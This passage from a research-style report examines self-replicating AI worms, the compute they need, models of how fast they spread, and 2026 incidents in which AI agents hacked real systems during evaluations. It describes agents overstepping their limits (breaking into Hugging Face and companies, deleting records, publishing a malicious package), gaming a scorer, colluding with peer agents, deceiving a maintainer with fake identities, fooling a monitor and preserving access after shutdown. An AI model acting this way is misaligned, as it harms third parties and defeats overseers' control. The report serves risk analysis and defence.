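Guan and colleagues emphasise that the worm can run on stolen computing power. Captured machines with suitable graphics cards run the model and handle requests from copies of the worm on smaller machines, so no AI provider could stop it by closing an account. The main experiment didn't fully test this arrangement. Because the researchers had only 30 cards, the model ran on a shared pool outside the simulated network, even after the worm had captured a machine that was supposed to have a card. In a separate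 test on machines with real cards, installation of the model succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model was trained. The researchers added three machines with such flaws and gave the worm published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could therefore keep exploiting new n-days without anyone retraining its model.

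### Success over several hops

Clark, in *Import AI 467*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, summarises the worm study with slightly different rates. Clark gives about 80% for finding the weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for installing a copy. Multiplying them gives the chance that one attempt produces a new copy:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

The difference between this 37% and the 32% above appears to come from how the rates were averaged. The worm makes many failed attempts on a resistant machine, which lowers a rate calculated from all attempts together. Guan and colleagues also averaged the rates for each machine, which gives every machine equal weight and produces figures close to Clark's.

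If a chain stops at its first failure, the chance of completing n hops is the success rate for one hop raised to the power n. The last column of the table is instead based on up to five independent attempts at each machine, which give a 90% chance of success per hop.

| Hops in a row | One attempt each, at 37% | One attempt each, at 32% | Up to five attempts each, at 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 32% | 90% |
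| 2 | 14% | 10% | 82% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 60% |

A chain of five copies almost never happens with one attempt per machine, but it happens more often than not with five attempts. Cheap compute therefore matters a great deal, because it makes retries affordable.

The last column overestimates the chance of success, since a machine that has resisted four attempts will probably resist a fifth. Guan and colleagues saw the spread slow down once most of the remaining machines were difficult to capture. But the single-attempt columns underestimate how far a worm can spread, because older copies keep running and can try other machines when one attempt fails. Capturing 27 machines would be almost impossible if a single failed attempt ended the spread.

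The rates for Qwen3.5-122B fall more steeply. In a second version of their chain experiment, Air and colleagues saved the state of each machine after a successful copy and used it as the starting point for many attacks on the next target. Excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The chance of succeeding on all three in a row is about one in 1,000, or one in 11,000 if refusals count as failures. Each target had a different flaw, so the decline may reflect harder targets as well as any deterioration in the copies.

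### How far the results apply to real networks

The most obvious weakness of both experiments is that the researchers planted the flaws. In Air and colleagues' tests, every target had a simple flaw and stored its login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. Guan and colleagues put at least one flaw on every machine in a network where all the machines could reach each other. They acknowledge that this is a worst case and that dividing a network into separate sections would greatly limit the worm.

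Both groups answer that these types of weakness are common in real organisations. Air and colleagues add that hacking ability is improving separately, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. The tests of exploit discovery partly support this answer, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have completed much longer simulated attacks than those in the self-copying experiments. But the self-copying experiments don't test whether a system can break into a typical machine, so their success rates can't predict how it would do on the open internet.

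No one tried to stop the agents, either. The targets had no active defences, and the worm left obvious traces, such as repeated use of the same stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues reply that they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and that an attacker could use the same model to avoid detection. Some real attackers already use agents to avoid detection, as in the espionage case that Anthropic linked to Russia, but Google found that the automated attack tools now in circulation are conspicuous. The first real worm of this kind would probably be conspicuous too.

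A copy of a model is also a very large file. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to transfer on a 100-megabit connection. Air and colleagues respond that companies that work with AI routinely move such files, that agents used several different transfer methods, and that copying took only 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intruder.

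The first of these replies is strong for companies that train or run AI models, which have most of the machines that could hold a copy. It is weaker for a hospital or a school, where a transfer of that size would stand out. The ten-day figure covers all kinds of intrusion, including those by people who move little data and take care to hide, so it is not a fair comparison. The objection is also weaker for smaller models. A quantised model of 27 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, and most copies of the Toronto worm didn't need to carry a model at all.

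Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck today is probably finding machines to copy to. They didn't test this step, because they gave each agent the name of its target. A system on its own would have to search the internet for machines that it could reach, break into and run a model on, and only a small fraction of servers have suitable graphics cards.

### Other ways a language model could reproduce

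All these systems copy a file, which produces an exact duplicate. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asks whether a language model could instead reproduce as living things do, with small inherited differences that natural selection could act on. Unlike exact duplicates, which can't evolve, a population of varied copies might gradually adapt to defences that stopped the original.

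In Hintze's main experiment, a very small model writes a short computer program that builds a new model and trains it to write the same program. New models sometimes make mistakes when writing the program, and these act as mutations. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal, because almost any random change breaks a program. When Hintze added comments to the program, which a computer ignores, a harmless mutation appeared, and all 20 offspring in the next generation inherited it.

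Hintze then asked other models to write a program of this kind. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models he ran on his own machines succeeded. The self-copying models in the main experiments had at most 1.2 million parameters and could do little except reproduce, so writing one falls far short of copying a capable AI system.

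To reproduce, a capable model would also have to pass on its knowledge. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models, by training a new model on text that the old one had written. The training took billions of tokens and days of computing time, and the new model acquired only part of the old one's knowledge. He concludes that it isn't yet practical for large models to reproduce this way.

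Copying the file takes so few resources by comparison that a system trying to spread would have little reason to do anything else. It could still adapt to some extent, because an agent's harness and stored notes can change while its weights stay the same. The Toronto worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts. Partly for this reason, the researchers placed the controls that confined the worm to the test network out of its reach.

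## How much compute a self-replicating system needs, and how fast it could spread

A copy of an AI system needs enough memory to hold its model and enough speed to do its work before somebody removes it. The Toronto worm and the agents in Air and colleagues' experiments ran their models on data-centre cards, which most homes and small offices don't have. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, examines whether much cheaper devices would be enough. It suggests that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across products such as smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes.

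### Three experiments on cheap hardware

Zhou and Freeman tested different parts of the process separately. In the first experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. The hardware ranged from Nvidia's tiny Jetson Nano boards to Apple computers and an AMD data-centre chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Conventional malware tends to fail on devices its author didn't plan for, so a worm that could adapt in this way could spread to more devices.

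The second experiment tested how little hardware a more capable model needs. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each, or about $825 in total, and connected them. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, so Zhou and Freeman gave each box two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

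For the third, they set up eight cloud machines that behaved like Android devices and planted an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, copy files to them, start a working model on each, and repeat the process. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested could finish unless GLM-5.2 directed the work. The smaller models could ask a larger model for help, but they didn't use that help well.

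However, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. Its weights take up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each machine. Switching off that server would probably have stopped the spread, because the other trials suggest the small models couldn't have continued alone. The machines also had an open debugging connection that required no login, which Zhou and Freeman acknowledge makes their result an upper bound on real-world success.

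### The gap between capable models and small devices

Models that can complete the whole replication process are too large for the devices, and smaller ones can't yet do it reliably. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes the study's description of a floor and a ceiling that don't yet cross. The floor is the minimum ability needed for replication, and the ceiling is the maximum ability that cheap hardware can support.

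Zhou and Freeman expect a small model (up to about 30 billion parameters) to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate, which they measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They call the date a rough estimate, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

The lag between open-weight and closed models provides a separate check on Anthropic's date. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it was between 3.4 and 6.8 months behind the best closed models, so it roughly matched the abilities they had at some point between late November 2025 and early March 2026. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' general performance within a year. Small models should therefore reach GLM-5.2's level by some time between late November 2026 and early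 March 2027. Anthropic's date is early in that range but reasonable.

However, models with the same general score might not be equally successful at replication. Small models already complete many of the individual steps but go wrong when they have to do them in sequence, and a general index may not reflect how well a model sustains a long task. The minimum requirement would also be higher on real devices that require a login, because the agent would have to break in first.

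A better harness could reduce the compute a self-replicating system needs. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in about a third of attempts in Palisade Research's tests, is within Anthropic's 30-billion-parameter limit, so in one sense a small model has already completed the whole process of self-replication. But Palisade's harness included a second agent to handle the installation, and each attempt had only one target, while Anthropic's agents had to keep the process going across eight machines.

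Copies could also improve a harness as they spread. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights didn't change, so the gain required no further training. Someone who deliberately released a worm could include such notes from the start.

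### What 0.39 tokens a second can do

At 0.39 tokens a second, a model would generate about 34,000 tokens a day and take about 30 days to generate a million. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimates of how long a model running at the boxes' speed would need to set up inference on a new device. Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours, and Gemma4-26B-A4B would take 71 to 150 hours. If Gemma generated tokens for that whole time, it would produce between 100,000 and 210,000.

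Searching for a software flaw takes far more computing. Lu and Chen's agents used about 3.9 million tokens per attempt to trigger a flaw that somebody had already found, which would take Gemma nearly four months on the television boxes. This overstates the delay, because many of an agent's tokens are text it reads, which computers usually process faster than text they write. But even a tenth of that time would be almost 12 days for one attempt. A worm that ran only on television boxes would have to rely on devices with very weak security or on exploits that somebody had given it.

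Adding boxes would let more copies run at once but wouldn't make any single copy finish sooner, so it would help only with work that the copies can divide, such as trying thousands of ideas. Anthropic gives the example of a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network that at its peak included more than two million hijacked devices, mostly Android television boxes. With 15 boxes per copy, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together they would generate 52,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Renting those chips would cost $120 an hour at the illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour.

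Tom's Hardware is right that this is an unimpressive return on two million break-ins. It also calculates that setting up all those devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, but that work would be divided among all the copies. A population that doubled every five days would grow from one copy to two million in 21 doublings, or 105 days.

### A simple model of the population

The speed of spread depends on how quickly copies reproduce and how quickly they disappear. Suppose that each copy makes b new copies a day, and that owners, internet providers and breakdowns remove a share d of all copies each day. While there are plenty of targets, a starting population N₀ grows to this size after t days:

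N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

The doubling time is ln 2 / (b − d), where ln 2 is about 0.69. If each copy makes 0.25 new copies a day (b) and 10% of copies disappear each day (d), the population doubles every 4.6 days. If 30% disappear each day, it halves about every 14 days. The population shrinks whenever copies disappear faster than new ones are made, so a defender doesn't have to find every copy to shrink it.

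Anthropic's setup times give a rough value for b. If a copy of Gemma does nothing but try to replicate and each attempt takes 71 hours, it can make about 0.34 attempts a day, or 0.16 if each attempt takes 150 hours. Multiplying by the success rate gives the number of new copies it makes a day.

A rough value for d comes from Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 92% of Mirai infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when customers weren't notified. If removal happened at a constant rate, those figures correspond to d = 0.18 and d = 0.10.

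| Time per attempt | Success rate | New copies per day | Doubling time with 74% removed in 14 days | Doubling time with 92% removed in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 hours | 45% | 0.15 | 12 days | Population shrinks |
| 71 hours | 84% | 0.28 | 3.7 days | 6.7 days |
| 150 hours | 45% | 0.07 | Population shrinks | Population shrinks |
| 150 hours | 84% | 0.13 | 18 days | Population shrinks |

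Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days, which fits the more favourable rows. The table combines measurements from different experiments, so its exact values are unreliable, but it does show that a slow replicator would be close to the line between growth and extinction. Better notes or a slightly faster device could start it growing, and a quarantine by internet providers could stop it.

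The table probably overstates how well a worm would do on television boxes, because a copy spread across 15 boxes stops working if it loses any of them. If owners removed each box independently at the slower Mirai rate, all 15 would last a full day only about 24% of the time. The system would need spare boxes and a reliable way to replace lost ones, or its groups would fail much faster than they could reproduce. Anthropic's boxes also shared a fast local network. Few homes have 15 boxes, so a real group would have to communicate over the internet, which would make it even slower.

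Growth also slows as the supply of targets runs out. If K devices are vulnerable, and a cleaned device can be infected again, the population changes each day by:

bN × (1 − N / K) − dN

The population levels off at K × (1 − d / b). With b = 0.25, this is 60% of the vulnerable devices if d is 0.10, and 28% if d is 0.18. Faster removal therefore leaves a smaller but permanent population, unless d exceeds b or somebody makes the devices secure. Cheap electronics often can't be secured. In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Bruce Schneier explains that owners cannot patch many such devices and must throw them away. This supports Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay", though the same arithmetic applies to ordinary malware on those devices.

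### Spread on faster machines

The numbers are very different for data-centre hardware. In Air and colleagues' chain from Canada to India, three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy made another every 54 minutes, and none failed, a single copy would become about 11,000 in 12 hours. Removals at even the faster Mirai rate would barely change that total, because they would eliminate less than a tenth of a group of copies in 12 hours.

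This result assumes that attempts never fail and targets never run out. If each attempt took 54 minutes but only a third succeeded, as with Qwen3.6-27B on the first target, there would be about 46 copies after 12 hours instead of 11,000. If no attempts failed but the copies could reach only 1,000 suitable machines, they would fill all of them within about nine hours and stop spreading.

Nobody has measured either quantity on the open internet, so a forecast of thousands of copies within hours depends mostly on an assumption about how many machines are vulnerable. The measured copying time supports only the claim that spread could be very fast if there were many such machines.

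### Ways to pay for the compute

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024, preserved by Longterm Wiki), from METR, which ran the first replication tests, describes how AI agents that no person controls could emerge, multiply, acquire resources and cause harm. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of these agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR still gave a dedicated test threshold for this threat lower priority than tests of adaptation and general autonomy. That seems sensible when testing capacity is limited, since a system without those abilities is unlikely to survive on its own for long.

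The danger depends partly on where the agents get their compute. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes several possibilities that Anthropic considered. A worm could capture home devices or break into data centres. It could also leave its model with a commercial provider and use stolen credentials to pay for inference, or earn money by selling its work on a freelancing site.

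| Source of compute | What it could supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Captured home devices | About 34,000 tokens a day from 15 television boxes | Very slow, and copies fail as owners remove boxes |
| Captured data-centre hardware | Enough speed to make a copy in about an hour | Fewer suitable machines, usually with better security |
| Stolen accounts | Sometimes over $100,000 of AI use in a day | The provider can close the account |
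| Earned money | Any machine the system can afford to rent | Must earn more than its rent and pass identity checks |

A stolen account can supply far more computing power than a large number of captured devices. In the thefts that Mandiant investigated, some victims' bills exceeded $100,000 in a day, while the capacity of a Kimwolf-sized fleet would rent for less than $3,000 a day. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because one includes a provider's markup, but the markup can't explain such a large gap. The account could also give access to a much better model, but the provider could cut off many copies of the system at once.

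Earning money honestly would be harder. A group of 15 television boxes couldn't earn a useful amount by selling tokens, because its daily output would be worth about 15 cents even at the hosted price of GLM-5.2, a much better model. A copy on a card rented at $3 an hour would have to earn $72 a day to stay running. If it earned $100 a day, it could save $28 a day and afford a week's rent for a second copy after 18 days.

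Anyone can run the same open-weight model and offer the same work, so competition should push the price of that work down towards the cost of the compute, leaving a replicating system little to save. Cheaper compute would lower both its rent and the price it could charge. Fraud has less of this problem because a victim's loss doesn't depend on what the scam message cost to write. A self-funding system would therefore have a financial reason to commit crimes, even if its original task had nothing to do with them.

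In Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, Zhou and Freeman suggest that self-replicating AI could spread as a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that breaks into data centres, or one that tricks people out of compute credits. They don't claim to know which route is most likely. The routes would call for different defences. Home internet providers would be best placed to slow the first, but could do little about the other two.

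A system could also combine them, as in a hybrid described by Tom's Hardware, where ordinary code handles routine spread and contacts a model only when something unexpected happens. Most infected devices then wouldn't need to run a model, as with the Toronto worm. A hybrid could spread faster than the population model's estimate for television boxes, since b would no longer depend on how quickly a $55 device generates tokens.

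### Whether the warning is plausible

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, argued that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer's reasons were that the researchers' software launched the agents, the researchers instructed the agents to spread, and the target machines required no login. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections, according to The Dispute Index.

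Kurtzer's first two points are a good reason not to treat the study as evidence about accidental spread, because no agent spread without being told to. They matter less for deliberate misuse, since a criminal would also launch the agent and tell it to spread. His point about the missing login is strong for whether models can hack well-protected equipment, but weaker for the devices Anthropic had in mind, because ordinary malware such as Kimwolf has already entered millions of them. The biggest problem for the headline claim is still that the only open-weight model to complete the test was far too big for the machines it reached.

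Anthropic's commercial interest in the result is another reason to wait for an independent group to repeat the study. But the main measurements are easy to check, and critics mostly dispute how to interpret them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. The evidence supports that more modest conclusion better than it supports a warning of imminent spread.

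Schneier thinks the danger is real but not new, since criminals already hijack household appliances to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords. He told Scripps News that AI adds "unprecedented speed and scale". The speed seems doubtful for a worm that runs its model on the appliances themselves. Tom's Hardware notes that a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, while Gemma would take days to set itself up on one group of television boxes. AI's main advantage there would be adaptability, which could keep the slower worm spreading after a patch had stopped a conventional one.

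Experts had a similar disagreement about Palisade's experiments in May. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who warned that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, called the test environments "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes to each new victim would be extremely noisy, meaning easy to detect.

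O'Reilly's objection is weaker for small models on home networks, which most households don't monitor, though internet providers might still notice. According to TechRadar, Anthropic expects multi-gigabyte transfers and unusual traffic between devices to reveal a worm, and a worm must spread more slowly to avoid detection. In the population model, spreading more quietly lowers both the death rate d and the birth rate b, so hiding doesn't necessarily help the worm population grow.

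### Elite exploits and the link between the two dangers

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study a different kind of worm, one that people build with AI's help to encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Such a worm doesn't need to carry a model. Halstead and Righetti say the main technical bottleneck is developing "elite exploits", which spread without any action by the user, let an attacker run code with extensive privileges, and work against widely used software.

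The history of the WannaCry and NotPetya worms supports this view. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Attackers used them in both worms within two months, so the rest of the work evidently didn't take long. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because it contained an accidental kill switch.

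Many more people might launch worms if they could get such exploits. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. In the default scenario, anyone could download the model, and it had no safeguards. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Using a separate risk model that combines attackers' ability and willingness with the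 likely damage, Halstead and Righetti estimated the increase in damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

These are educated guesses about a hypothetical situation. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. They had also read an earlier version of the report, which may have pulled their answers toward its conclusions. The agreement on the size of the risk is therefore weaker evidence than if the groups had worked independently. The historical case for the bottleneck is more convincing than any of the dollar figures.

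Automated zero-day discovery could help self-replicating AI spread by supplying elite exploits. Finding one may take a great deal of compute, but the search has to succeed only once, and every copy of a worm can then use the exploit with almost no additional compute. In the population model, an elite exploit would raise b, because more break-ins would succeed, and K, because more machines would be vulnerable. It would also remove the obstacle that Palisade and Anthropic left out of their tests by planting flaws or leaving a connection open.

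An attacker who only wants to cause damage would have little reason to include a model in the worm, since gigabytes of weights would slow it down and make it easier to notice. The attacker might use AI only before releasing the worm. An agent that spreads by accident, however, must take its model along or keep access to one elsewhere. It could still find an exploit while running on its operator's hardware, where it has plenty of compute, and use that exploit to reach much weaker machines.

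The survey's median expert expected AI to give hackers this level of help in 2031, and the median skilled forecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. They don't think AI has reached this level, because nobody has publicly released Mythos without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of equal ability would. The open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, but that test used known flaws in a single browser, so it doesn't show that a moderately skilled hacker could use the model to build an elite exploit. A trial with such hackers would test this more directly.

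## Incidents in which AI agents acted on real systems without permission

Researchers told the agents in the self-copying experiments to break in and spread, but in 2026 agents also broke into real organisations' systems without being asked. Most of the best-documented cases happened while AI developers or a government institute were testing how well models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has counted 44 cases in which the big AI companies' agents escaped a test environment, made up results or did something their users didn't want.

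### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must build a working exploit for a given flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

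According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found one another, starting on 8 July, through an internal service that supplied them with software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents reached the internet through flaws in the service that its maker didn't know about, and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from 11 to 13 July.

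OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the attack required an emergency response but caused no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or its customers.

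OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the same internal service since May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took the compromised version offline, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to communicate. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later, while investigating an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems.

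OpenAI and METR explain the attack slightly differently. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the secret text that proves a task is complete. They assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the text, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the text. METR's explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents could already generate the text and had little need to steal it.

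The agents were therefore pursuing a passing score rather than doing the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing by running risky experiments that might help the others. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it because it would help the group and because they tended to help their "peers".

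METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In each incident, Claude had to find a flag in a simulated network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. It therefore didn't need a zero-day exploit to reach the internet, and it entered real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

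In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In a later, more thorough assessment, Anthropic reported that the model had also deleted records. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but carried on, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

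Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One firm's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. Earlier in the run, the model had needed a phone number to open an email account and, without being told to, had tried to get money to pay for one. It failed, but METR's 2023 replication tests had included raising money among the abilities an independent agent would need.

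In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations before publishing its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring, although a model reviewing transcripts can be misled. In an Anthropic trial,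 a new monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but changed its view after further experiments. When staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

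Staff also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point in the run, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model took harmful steps about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when told outright in a message that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. The misconfiguration still mattered, because none of the four incidents could have happened without an internet connection.

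### Tests with open internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

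Some agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to complete without going outside it. This can't fully explain their behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or told them to leave the public alone.

### Incidents elsewhere

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got past the controls on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. No patient records were found.

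In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told AI agents to obtain official answers to problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes how about 40 agents probed Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records. The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and found the real server again.

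Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The instructions ruled out giving up, so the case is weak evidence of how the model would act on an ordinary task.

Another October incident involved ARTEX, the freely available hacking tool that the FBI says criminals have been using. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that ARTEX broke into WorkOS, a US technology company, while a security researcher was testing the tool. It took customers' names, contact details and parts of their conversations with sales and support staff. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system five days later, after the bulk download had finished.

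The researcher came forward, said the break-in was an accident and reported having deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed from technical evidence that the researcher's tool was responsible, but the evidence can't establish what the researcher intended. If the researcher's account is true, this is the clearest example of how wider access adds to the risk of accidents. One person using a downloaded harness caused the break-in, and WorkOS had left an old internal application open to the internet.

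### Access, exfiltration and replication

All these incidents involved unauthorised access or attempts to gain it. Several also involved exfiltration of private data.

| Incident | Information taken | What agents left behind | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Credentials, private data and code | Remote-control software on Hugging Face's machines | A passing score, for themselves and other agents |
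| Opus 4.7 | Credentials and company data | Deleted records | The flag |
| Mythos 5 | A security firm's credentials | A malicious package, online for about an hour | The flag |
| AISI's tests | None reported | Fake accounts and a proposed code change on GitHub | Solving the challenge |
| WorkOS | Customer details and conversations | None reported | Unclear, during a test of the tool |

None of these accounts describes an agent taking its own weights or leaving a working copy of itself on an outside machine. Anthropic rules out self-exfiltration in its first three incidents. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents controlled programs on other companies' computers, but their models ran on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down the models. That would not have been enough if a copy had been running elsewhere.

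RepliBench divides replication into four stages. The agents at Hugging Face made progress on the first, obtaining compute, because they gained enough control to start new workloads on outside machines. But nobody has reported that those machines could have run a large model, or that the agents tried the other three stages.

Some agents preserved information beyond their own runs. SiliconANGLE, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI agents posted messages on a public wiki, DSeWiki, including advice on preserving information after an agent shuts down. When a moderator began deleting the messages in June, the agents made backup pages. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service. Access can therefore persist after the agents that gained it have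 stopped, even if no model has been copied.

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". The evidence supports that view best for hacking and coordination. It is much weaker for self-replication, because copying themselves would have done little to help these agents pass their tests. An agent might have more reason to copy itself if its task needed more time or computing power than it had.

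### How often incidents happen

Anthropic's original three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about 2 per 100,000. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per 100,000, even if incidents occur independently. The rate also depends heavily on what one counts.

| Runs counted | Incidents or affected runs | Rate |
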